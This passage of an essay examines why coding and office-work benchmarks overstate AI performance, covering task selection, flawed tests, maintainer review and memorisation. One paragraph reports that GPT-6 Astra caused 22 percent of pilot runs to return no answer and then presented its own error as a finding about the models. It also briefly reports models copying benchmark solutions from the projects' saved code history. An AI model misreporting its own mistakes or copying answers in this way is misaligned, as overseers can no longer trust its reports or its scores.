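Only one pull request in 40 became a task. Many pull requests don't fix a bug, so this ratio doesn't show how many bugs were lost, but the filter clearly changed the mix of cases. Django, a framework for building websites, supplied 18 percent of the pull requests and 37 percent of the tasks. Matplotlib, which draws charts, supplied almost as many pull requests as Django but only 8 percent of the tasks, perhaps because automatic tests are less likely to detect a badly drawn chart. This raises the score of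 a model that is good at Django, even though nobody set out to favour Django.

Jimenez and colleagues guarded against hindsight more carefully than most writers of hospital cases do. The description given to the model includes only text written before the first change in the pull request, so the people who wrote it hadn't seen the finished fix. Some issues do suggest a solution. Brand and Denain (2025), in Epoch AI's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, argue that this is normal in open-source projects, many of which ask people to suggest one when they report a bug.

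The first models did very badly. Claude 2, the best of those in the original evaluation, solved 1.96 percent of the tasks. To make testing cheaper and less discouraging, the team released a smaller version called SWE-bench Lite, which excluded a task if:

- its description contained an image, an outside link, or a reference to another issue, another pull request or a specific saved version of the code;
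- its description was shorter than 40 words;
- the original fix changed more than one file, made more than three separate edits, or created or deleted a file;
- its tests checked the wording of an error message.

The team then drew 300 tasks from those left. According to SWE-bench's website, the selection preserved the full benchmark's range of difficulty, but most of the exclusions would tend to make the tasks easier. All six models with published results on both versions scored higher on Lite. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, scored 1.3 percent on the full benchmark and 2.7 percent on Lite. The Lite score represents only eight tasks, so the doubling means little by itself, but the higher scores across all six models are stronger evidence that Lite is easier.

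The 40-word minimum excludes requests that are clear to someone who knows the project. "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command" has eight words, and a Django developer would know what to do with it.

### The score that doubled

OpenAI suspected that many SWE-bench tasks were impossible, so it asked 93 Python developers to review 1,699 of them, chosen at random (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether its description was too vague and whether its tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any developer rated it 2 or 3 on either question, or if it had another major problem. This eliminated 68.3 percent of the tasks. OpenAI built the 500-task SWE-bench Verified from the rest, keeping as many of the longest tasks as it could and choosing the others at random.

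GPT-4o's best score rose from 16 percent on the original benchmark to 33.2 percent on Verified. The model and the best-performing scaffold were the same, so the change came almost entirely from the selection of tasks.

The two scores also indicate how GPT-4o did on the tasks that OpenAI removed. If x is its success rate on them, and the 500 tasks are typical of all those that passed the review, then:

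0.317 × 33.2 + 0.683 × x = 16, so x is about 8 percent

GPT-4o was therefore about four times as likely to solve a task that passed the review as one that failed it. But it solved some of the rejected tasks, so they weren't all impossible. OpenAI expected this, because one reviewer's objection was enough to remove a task.

OpenAI concluded that it had underestimated the model's ability because some tasks were broken. In one of them, a user reported that a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required the program to display a warning in the exact words the project's developers had agreed on. The model couldn't see that discussion, so failing this task isn't evidence that a model is bad at programming.

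Brand and Denain consider the review necessary, but point out that it left tasks with clear descriptions and unambiguous solutions, which is "not the messy reality most engineers face". On this view, the original benchmark contained some of the ordinary confusion of software work, and the reviewers removed much of it along with the faulty tests.

Verified contains quicker tasks, which OpenAI tried to rule out as the explanation for the increase. The reviewers estimated that 77.8 percent of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, compared with 91 percent in Verified. This difference can't explain much of it. Even if GPT-4o had solved none of the longer original tasks, it would have solved 16 / 0.778 = 20.6 percent of the shorter ones, and the new mix would have raised its score only to 18.7 percent. A shift toward quicker tasks among the shorter ones could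 have raised it further, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar length, most clearly among those estimated to take less than an hour.

(The estimates are rough. According to Brand and Denain, engineers working with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fixed four of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes. They took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.)

This breakdown is good evidence that OpenAI didn't merely pick quick tasks, but it can't show whether the removed tasks were broken or just messy. Reviewers estimated the time assuming the task had no problems. They would have rated a vague task at 15 minutes whether nobody could have known what its tests required or a short question to the maintainers would have cleared it up. Removing the task raises the score for 15-minute tasks in either case.

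Reviewers found a serious problem with the description in 38.3 percent of all tasks and with the tests in 61.1 percent. OpenAI removed 68.3 percent in total, so only 7.2 percent of all tasks were removed without a serious objection to their tests. Between 23 and 30 percent of all tasks had a clear description but unfair tests. Those tasks were broken, and they make up between a third and 44 percent of the removals. More than half of the removed tasks had a vague description, and at least four-fifths of those also had unfair tests.

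A vague description and an unfair test often go together because the test checks for something missing from the description. Programmers get vague requests at work too, but they can ask what the person wanted. SWE-bench gives the model nobody to ask and marks a reasonable guess as a failure. So neither GPT-4o's 16 percent nor its 33 percent is a good estimate of how it would have done on messy work with a colleague to ask.

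### Asking the way users ask

Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, measured how vague real requests are and what happens when benchmark tasks become equally vague. They used recordings of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, and kept the opening request if it asked for new code or help with a bug. This left 1,589 requests, more than half of which contained text written by an AI or another tool. They removed these and a few others, then compared the remaining 718, which users had written themselves, with 1,229 tasks from Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks in several programming languages.

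| | Real requests | Benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of the problem, with little or nothing else | 88% | 7% |
| Bug reports that state the desired behaviour | 5% | 74% |
| Bug reports with steps to reproduce the fault | 9% | 67% |
| Bug reports that describe the user's system | 3% | 26% |
| Feature requests that give a motivation | 9% | 96% |

About 87 percent of the real requests were worded casually, while 94 percent of the benchmark tasks were worded formally. The mix of cases also differed, with feature requests making up 41 percent of the real requests but only 14 percent of Verified.

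Kim and colleagues then took 381 of the benchmark tasks and had GPT-5.4 split each description into parts and rewrite them in a casual style. Their main test, RealSWE-Bench, uses only the problem statement for about three-quarters of the tasks and adds minor details, such as dates or links, to the rest. The code and hidden tests stay the same. This comes close to measuring the editing term in the arithmetic of selection, because the models receive both a polished and a plain version of the same task. The medical studies made no equivalent comparison. However, the plain versions were an AI's imitation of what users write.

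All seven models solved fewer tasks with the realistic requests. The table gives the average of three runs.

| Model | Original description | Realistic request | Change for bugs, in points | Change for features, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −7.6 | −2.5 |
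| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −10.2 | −0.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −5.2 | −2.8 |

Scores fell by an average of 6.4 points, 9.1 for bugs and 3.7 for features. Each model lost between 10 and 16 percent of its original score. MiMo V2.5 Pro also rose from fourth place to second, passing Qwen3.7 Plus, which cost about two and a half times as much per task. Someone choosing between those two by their original scores would have paid more for a model that did no better on realistic requests.

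To see which information mattered, the team removed one kind at a time and tested four of the models. Removing the minor details, the description of the user's system and the steps to reproduce the bug lowered scores by only 1.8 points in total. Also removing the desired behaviour lowered them by another 8 points, with a clear drop for every model. For features, removing the motivation lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, although the drop was statistically significant for only one of the four models. Casual wording by itself made some models do slightly better and others slightly worse.

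A sentence such as "it should return an empty list instead of crashing" would help more than a page of technical details, but very few users write one. Kim and colleagues suggest that coding agents could ask for one before they start work.

In *Saving SWE-Bench*, Garg, Steenhoek and Huang had earlier rewritten benchmark tasks to resemble real requests. According to Kim and colleagues, that study changed several features of the text at once, so it's hard to tell which ones affected the scores. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, goes further by testing models on prompts from real coding sessions. But it keeps its benchmark private, so outsiders can't inspect the tasks.

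The 6.4-point drop probably doesn't match the loss a user would see. A user can correct a misunderstanding in the next message, whereas the benchmark allows only one message, so the loss in practice may be smaller. The hidden tests also still check for everything in the original description, including things the shortened request no longer mentions, so part of the drop comes from the same unfairness that OpenAI's reviewers had tried to remove. In some of those cases the model will have built something a real user would have accepted, and in others it will have guessed wrong about what the user wanted.

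The choice of tasks also had an effect. Kim and colleagues could remove a piece of information only if the original description contained it, so they needed tasks with unusually complete descriptions. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 54 percent of the tasks they kept and 63 percent of those they left out, so the selection favoured harder tasks. It may also have favoured tasks that lose more when their descriptions are shortened.

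The largest gap in the evidence is that the study didn't test any of the strongest models. Kim and colleagues name GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 as missing, and stronger models have appeared since. A better model might work out the desired behaviour from the surrounding code, in which case its score would fall very little. Among the seven models tested, however, the better ones didn't show smaller drops. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest original score and fell 8 points, while MiniMax M3 had the lowest and fell 4.

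### Tests that are too strict or too lenient

The 2024 review left some broken tasks in Verified. OpenAI later examined 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 82 of these tasks (59.4 percent), which is 16 percent of the whole benchmark. A year earlier, Brand and Denain had estimated 5 to 10 percent from a smaller sample of unsolved tasks.

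The most common flaw was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. For one task, the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out this kind of task in 2023, but neither their program nor OpenAI's three reviewers caught this one. In another task, the description covers only one of the three issues fixed by the original pull request, but the tests check all three.

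Claude Opus 5 scored about 97 percent, with at least 90 percent at every level of difficulty, according to Vals AI, a company that tests models. If those 82 tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a model couldn't score much above 84 percent. The higher score is partly because models had seen some of the fixes in their training data.

Verified's tests can also be too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a stricter set of tests for the same tasks, which lowered the scores of leading systems by about 11 to 17 points. Claude Opus 4.5 with a simple scaffold fell from 74.4 to 58 percent, and one system rose from eighth place to second because its score fell less than the others. Some of the new tests may be unfair, since adding tests increases the risk of rejecting a valid solution. But unfair tests are unlikely to account for drops this large in every system, so many of the changes that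 passed the original tests were probably incomplete.

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in July after a similar audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic check flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Human engineers, five to each task, judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30 percent.

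*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post, presents a separate audit of the entire benchmark and judges 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable. This is consistent with OpenAI's higher figure, which also includes tasks that were too easy to pass. According to the engineers, the main problem with 9.4 percent of the tasks was that an incomplete fix could pass. Subtracting these from 34.1 percent leaves 24.7 percent, close to the top of the LessWrong audit's range.

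Strict tests and missing or misleading instructions lower the score of a model that works honestly from the description, while lenient tests raise it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the flaws that lower scores seem to be more than twice as common as those that raise them. Yet the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, which is higher than a model should reach if a quarter of the tasks were unsolvable. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' saved history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

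OpenAI traces many of the flaws to the source of the tasks. Programmers write issues and pull requests for each other, often over a long discussion, and write tests to check one particular change. They don't write any of this so that a stranger can solve the problem alone and have a computer mark the result. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing AI. These should have fairer tests, but they would also depend on those developers' idea of a good task, and few of them are likely to write requests as vague as "this crashes, fix it".

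## From passing tests to accepted work

Even a fair test checks only what a program does when it runs. One task from stdlib, a JavaScript library, is to write a function that cuts up text correctly when the text contains emoji. The project's developers wrote 26 tests for it. In one of them, the input is a tulip, a slice of pizza and a pointing hand, and the function must return the second symbol, the pizza. A function that does this passes, even if it has no documentation, breaks the project's formatting rules or duplicates code already in the library. Maintainers could refuse it for any of those reasons, none of which appears in the request.

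A gap between passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers is an error in scoring. It would exist even if the tasks were a random sample of all programming work. It can be added to the earlier arithmetic for case mix and editing. Let q be the chance that an AI passes the tests on a published task, and a the chance that the people responsible for the code would accept its solution. As before, s is the chance that the task gets into the benchmark. The scoring error is then:

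E[(q − a)s] / E[s]

The gap between passing tests and being accepted is an average over the tasks in the benchmark. Researchers can measure it by having someone review solutions that an AI has already submitted. They don't need tasks from outside the benchmark, so the result isn't direct evidence of whether published cases are easier than routine ones.

### Maintainers review AI's changes

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers worked on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They said whether they would merge each change into the project's code, without being told whether a person or an AI had written it.

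The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, all of which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68 percent. Reviewers evidently differ in what they will accept, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent. If the maintainers accepted 34 percent of a model's changes, its adjusted rate would be 50 percent.

Adjusted acceptance rates were 24 points below test scores on average, and about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment based on the human comparison, the gap would have been 35 points. Even the adjusted gap is several times the 6.4 points that models lost in RealSWE when requests became as vague as real ones, although the two studies tested different models.

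METR assumed that the maintainers would have refused every change that failed the tests. METR checked this by reviewing 31 such changes on 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected a valid change on only one issue. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit of Verified, but an unfair test doesn't reject a valid change when the change is bad anyway, and OpenAI looked only at tasks that were hard for o3. METR's 31 changes weren't a random sample either.

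Some changes were refused because of their style or the project's coding standards. Others broke something else in the program or didn't fix the reported problem, and the tests had missed it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

The table shows how this affects an AI's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do a task that the AI has a 50 percent chance of completing.

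| Model | Time horizon by automatic tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second when the models are scored by the tests but ties for last when they are scored by the maintainers' decisions. The exact time horizons are unreliable because most SWE-bench tasks are short and METR had to extrapolate, but the tests clearly gave much longer horizons than the maintainers' decisions did.

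The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. Test scores rose about 10 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a very wide margin of error.

METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient. But the review was also harsh, because each model had a single attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR thought better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old.

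### Passing the tests with work left to do

An earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), gave a worse result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from stdlib and Hypothesis, a Python testing tool, each of which had taken the projects' developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The AI passed all the developers' tests in 38 percent of its attempts, plus or minus 19 points. METR's staff then read its solutions to 15 of the issues and judged that none could be merged without changes.

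Only four of those 15 solutions had passed the tests.

| Problem | Four solutions that passed | Eleven solutions that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 1 | 100% |
| Too few new tests | 4 | 91% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 3 | 89% |
| Formatting or similar faults | 3 | 73% |
| Other poor-quality code | 2 | 64% |

Except in the first row, solutions that passed had about as many problems as those that failed. One column covers only four solutions, so a real difference could easily go unnoticed.

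All four passing solutions included too few tests of their own, a flaw the maintainers in the later study were told to ignore. That helps explain why those maintainers accepted about half of the passing changes, while METR's staff accepted none. The 2025 tasks were also much larger, with human solutions averaging more than 500 lines, compared with 17 in the SWE-bench sample.

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to finish a solution that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original developer took for the whole task. So the AI had done useful work that a yes-or-no acceptance rate doesn't measure. Both projects also have unusually strict standards, and a programmer writing a script for personal use might have accepted the same code.

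This comparison also concerns scoring, but METR warned of a selection effect. It had chosen only issues for which the developers had written tests, and these issues may be more clearly defined than most.

### Rating tasks for messiness

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, came closer to measuring the effect of selection. The study, also from METR, rated the tasks in two of its test collections on 16 "messiness" factors that the researchers expected to be more common in real work. These included whether:

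- the situation was unfamiliar;
- the environment could change while the AI was working;
- a mistake could be impossible to undo;
- the AI had no easy way to check its answer.

Each task scored one point for every factor that applied to it. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. The researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

For each extra point, the success rate was about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length alone would predict. If routine tasks had on average two more of these factors than the tasks in a test, the test would overstate routine performance by roughly 16 points. This estimate assumes that the factors themselves cause the failures, which the study couldn't establish. Extending it to the research paper would be even riskier, because no task in the collections was nearly as messy.

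The researchers also chose factors they thought would be hard for the models of the time, which could exaggerate the effect. One factor was whether a person had to help with the scoring, so the ratings don't completely isolate the effect of selection.

Progress was similar on cleaner and messier tasks. Among tasks that take a person less than an hour, success rates in both groups rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. A test made of clean tasks would have overstated AI's success rate throughout that period but shown about the right rate of improvement. This is good evidence that AI was not improving only on tidy problems, at least within the range of messiness the study covered.

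Making a task messier doesn't always make it harder for an AI. One task was to find a fact in a folder of documents. Kwa and colleagues replaced the helpful file names with meaningless ones and removed the name of the report containing the answer from the instructions. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34 to 50 percent. The original instructions had called the report the "AR report", but its actual name was "ARA report", so the model often searched for the wrong name, found nothing and guessed. When the instructions didn't name the report, the model searched more widely.

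The study also included a small test on five recent issues from METR's own code, whether or not a computer could check the solutions. The code's maintainers graded the results. One issue contained two separate jobs, so there were six tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, o1 averaged about 0.9 on two of them and zero on the other four.

One of the tasks o1 failed was to write simple comments in ten files. A maintainer did it in less than five minutes, but three AI models failed in about 30 attempts. An outside contractor took 93 minutes and still left small faults. Contractors generally took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on these tasks, and the models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. Maintainers were faster largely because they knew the code, and a benchmark designed for strangers seldom requires that knowledge. This is direct evidence about selection, but six tasks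 and three old models aren't enough to estimate the size of the effect reliably.

### Developers at work

METR's best-known workplace result is now mainly of historical interest. In early 2025, it recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects. Each completed about 16 issues from their normal work, with only the very longest excluded, according to a talk summary by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2025). METR randomly decided for each issue whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, although the developers believed it was making them faster (METR, *June–August 2025 progress report*, 2025).

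The best models of the time could solve 40 to 52 percent of SWE-bench Verified's tasks on their own, so the slowdown surprised METR too. The trial's tasks were close to routine cases, but it measured how people worked with AI rather than what AI could do alone. Developers had to write instructions, wait, read the results and repair them, and many results would have been unusable. The trial therefore doesn't separate the effect of easier benchmark tasks from the effect of the time developers spent supervising the AI.

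By 2026, newer models were speeding developers up, but METR couldn't reliably estimate by how much (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026). Developers had withheld tasks that they expected AI to accelerate, presumably because they didn't want to risk doing them by hand. The tasks most likely to show a large benefit were thus the least likely to enter the trial, and this negative covariance makes the measured speed-up too small.

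### Office and freelance work

Tests of AI on other kinds of work often use real jobs, but they also select which ones. Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, tested AI agents on 322 jobs that clients had posted and paid for. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* explains that human freelancers had already completed every job to the client's satisfaction. The test therefore left out jobs that clients cancelled, disputed or described too badly for anyone to finish, much as published teaching cases leave out patients whom nobody diagnosed.

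Expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each Upwork job, and an agent failed the job if it missed a critical one. This grading is closer to a client's judgment than a fixed set of software tests is, so it reduces the scoring error, but it doesn't correct for how the jobs were selected.

The Remote Labor Index also uses freelance projects, 240 of them. A reader commenting on Epoch AI's newsletter quoted an early result in which the best agent could fully automate 2.5 percent of the projects. About 46 percent of the failures were below professional standard, and another 36 percent were incomplete or in an unusable format. Those figures date from the time of GPT-5 and are a poor guide to current models.

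In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) examined the Remote Labor Index and two other tests of office work. They expected progress on all three to accompany real usefulness, but also found that the tasks were well-defined and relatively self-contained, so an AI could score highly without being able to do a whole job. Their criticism concerns which tasks were selected, and it rests on their reading of those tasks rather than a comparison with ordinary work.

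One of the three, OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), built its tasks from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. They worked in 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which covers a newer benchmark, argues that this is the wrong way to choose tasks because AI's impact is very uneven and many tasks already don't justify paying for the strongest models. The benchmark's 206 tasks come from chip design, trading, biology and other fields where its creators expect those models to matter most. They deliberately left out government and real estate. That makes sense for comparing expensive models, but a city council could learn little about its own work from the results.

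Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular work, including planning research and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, judged the results by the standards they apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 percent of the criteria on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

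In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit on other models' output too low, and 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. A test that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report could have missed the error. The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment.

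In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two newest leaders, met the employee standard. This is the most recent evidence that a top benchmark score doesn't guarantee acceptable work, but it comes from one small organisation whose work is mostly research. The result also combines the effects of task selection and scoring, because both differ from those in an ordinary benchmark.

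Epoch AI's selection of tasks also lowered the scores. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If the task had counted as much as each of the five remaining categories, and Fable 5.1 had met all the task's criteria, its average would have been about 71 percent instead of 65.

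## Published answers in training data, and other causes of a gap

Epoch AI took its tasks from its own current work, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Most benchmarks lack that protection. Published cases have been selected and polished, and AI companies can also collect them as training text. If a model scores well on published cases and does worse in ordinary work, the cause could be selection, memorisation or both. Replacing old conference cases with this year's would deal with memorisation but not selection.

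### Comparisons that separate the two

Researchers can tell the causes of a gap apart by comparing cases that differ in only one respect. A model's training cut-off is the date its training data ends.

| Cases | Selected and edited? | Could the model have trained on them? |
|---|---|---|
| Published before the cut-off | Yes | Yes |
| Published after the cut-off | Yes | No |
| Selected but never published | Yes | No |
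| Routine and never published | No | No |

If a model does worse on cases published after its training cut-off than on earlier ones, memorisation is a likely reason. If it does worse on unpublished routine cases than on selected cases it can't have seen, selection is the more likely reason. Both inferences assume that the groups of cases are otherwise alike, but the 2024 conferences might be harder than the 2021 ones.

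### Little sign of memorisation in medicine

The training data of OpenAI's o1-preview ended in October 2023, and Brodeur and colleagues divided their 143 conferences at that date. The model listed the right diagnosis in 79.8 percent of the earlier cases (87 of 109) and 73.5 percent of the later ones (25 of 34). If the model were equally good at both, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance more than half the time (p = 0.59). With only 34 later cases, the true difference could be anywhere from about 10 points in favour of the later cases to 23 points in favour of the earlier ones. If memorisation caused the whole 6-point gap, it would have raised the overall score by about 5 points.

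A memorisation effect of that size could account for most of the gap in one earlier comparison, where o1-preview did 7 points better on 70 conferences, all from before the cut-off, than o1 did on emergency patients at admission. That would leave little of the gap for selection to explain.

Nori and colleagues kept the 56 newest SDBench cases hidden until they had finished designing Microsoft's MAI-DxO. AI systems did at least as well on these cases as on the full set, whereas memorisation of older cases would be expected to have the opposite effect. A caption in the paper describes the newer cases as "provably outside the training corpora", but according to the main text, only most of them came after the models' training cut-offs. The doctors attempted no older cases, so their scores can't show whether the newer ones were easier.

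Researchers have never publicly released the six diagnostic cases from the 1994 software comparison, to prevent memorisation. On these cases, the median score was 97 percent for o1-preview and 92 percent for GPT-4. They were scored differently from the conferences, but the results show that models can do very well on selected cases they haven't seen.

All three results suggest that memorisation explains little of the models' success in medicine. But the samples of 34, 56 and six cases are too small to rule out an effect of 5 or 10 points, and the models are old, so newer ones could have memorised more.

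### Stronger evidence in software

Nori and colleagues note that the journal's cases are behind a paywall, though models may have trained on some of them anyway. Popular open-source code is much harder to keep out of training data. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined six collections of bugs and found that more than 85 percent of the source projects were in The Stack v2, a large public collection of training code. More than half of the fixes were still in the projects' code. A model can therefore learn a fix by training on a recent copy of the program, without seeing the bug report.

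OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of memorisation and faulty tests. It began to suspect memorisation when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. This is unusually good evidence of memorisation, because the model used memorised information to meet a requirement it couldn't otherwise have identified.

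OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini produced the exact change to a rule for valid usernames. OpenAI didn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model remembered or how much this raised its score. The same method found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI later rejected because of its flawed tasks.

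The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* noted that OpenAI may have a strategic interest in calling the benchmark contaminated, since contamination can make rivals look better. But OpenAI implicated its own model too, and academic researchers have found similar signs. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025), models read only a bug report and the project's name, then guessed which file needed changing. The highest accuracy was 76 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 53 percent on projects outside SWE-bench.

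### Disguising the code

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated how much familiarity adds to a score. They gave models the same SWE-bench Verified tasks with the project's files and functions renamed, the code reordered, and the part near the bug rewritten without changing its behavior. They also reworded the bug reports.

| Model | Original code | Disguised code |
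|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |

Renaming caused most of the drop in scores, while rewording the bug reports alone lowered them by at most 2 points. Gemini's score fell the most, but its 300 tasks were those with the strongest evidence of memorisation.

The disguise might have made the tasks harder. To check this, Chen and colleagues tried it on 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27 percent) with the disguise and 19 without it. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise had reduced the number of tasks the model solved by about a quarter, which here would have been a drop of four or five tasks. This suggests that the disguise didn't make the tasks harder, but the sample is small.

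Losing familiar names is different from losing a remembered answer. In one Django task, the model took 37 actions with the original code and 217 with the disguised version, but reached the same fix both times. Knowing where things are in Django is a real advantage in work on Django, but it won't help with a company's private code, for which the disguised scores are probably the better guide.

Wu and colleagues instead removed the tasks whose fixes a model had probably seen. The ten leading entries on SWE-bench Verified then scored 4 to 8 points lower, or 5 to 12 percent below their original scores. On tasks that would take a person one to four hours, they lost a fifth or more of their scores, though only 21 to 25 such tasks remained. The loss fell from 42.5 percent of the score for 2023 models to 5.2 percent for 2025 models. Newer models therefore seem to depend less on remembered fixes,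 even though they have had more chances to see them.

This method can err in either direction. The remaining tasks may be unusually hard, because the developers had later removed or rewritten the fixes for most of them, but the models may still have seen an older copy of the code. All ten entries also failed on 30 tasks even though their models had probably seen the fixes, and in 16 of these the main problem was finding the right place in the code.

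Other public benchmarks show less sign of memorisation. *DDBench* (2026), which covers bugs in systems spread across several computers, found no strong evidence of it. Of 204 successful AI repairs, 44 shared no line with the original fix. *SWE Atlas* (2026) also found that successful solutions differed from the originals. But Wu and colleagues point out that a model can remember the idea behind a fix and write different code, so comparing code can rule out copying more easily than it can rule out memorisation.

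### New tasks are also different tasks

Several groups keep collecting recent bugs so that models can't have trained on them. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) tested the same models with the same simple scaffold on SWE-bench Verified and on tasks from March and April 2025. DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored 39.7 percent on Verified and 21.3 percent on the newer tasks, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 18.1 and 11.2 percent. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reported a drop from 43.2 to 19.25 percent with identical settings.

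The new tasks are also less carefully selected than the old ones, so these drops don't measure the effect of memorisation alone. Badertdinov and colleagues collected their tasks automatically and warn that some may be badly described or unsolvable. GPT-4o's score doubled when OpenAI's reviewers removed problematic tasks from the original SWE-bench, although the model had memorised no more than before, so selection alone can produce a gap this large.

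GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8 percent on Verified, 35.6 percent on disguised versions of the same tasks and 17.3 percent on the newer tasks. If the disguise removed all the benefit of familiarity and had no other effect, familiarity explains about 11 of the 29.5 points between the first and last scores, and differences between the tasks, including how people selected them, explain the other 18 or so.

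*SWE-bench Goes Live!* also compared new tasks from projects already in SWE-bench with new tasks from other projects. The best system solved 22.96 percent of the first group and 18.89 percent of the second, even though the other projects were generally smaller and simpler. Familiarity with a project may therefore help even when the task is new, but the difference of about 4 points is a small part of the overall drop.

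Sometimes the task itself contains the answer. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined 251 tasks that a GPT-4 agent had passed and found the solution written in the bug report or its comments for 82 of them. When they excluded these and the changes that passed only because of weak tests, the agent's score fell from 12.5 to 4 percent. On issues from after the training cut-off, it scored 0.55 percent. Anyone who compared the 12.5 and 0.55 percent scores without accounting for the leaked solutions would have wrongly attributed much of the fall to memorisation.

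### Other reasons for a gap

Even without memorisation, a gap between test and practice may not be caused by how the cases were selected. To isolate the effect of selection, researchers need to change the cases while keeping the model, its inputs, the scoring and the set-up the same. Most comparisons change several of these at once.

**Older models.** Field studies take so long that their models are often out of date by publication. Penda's trial, for instance, used GPT-4o. Researchers can check for this by running a newer model on the field study's stored cases. If the gap disappears, the old model was the cause, but age can't explain a gap that remains when both tests use the same model. On the same 70 conferences, o1-preview outscored GPT-4 by 16 points, so one model generation can easily look like a large selection effect.

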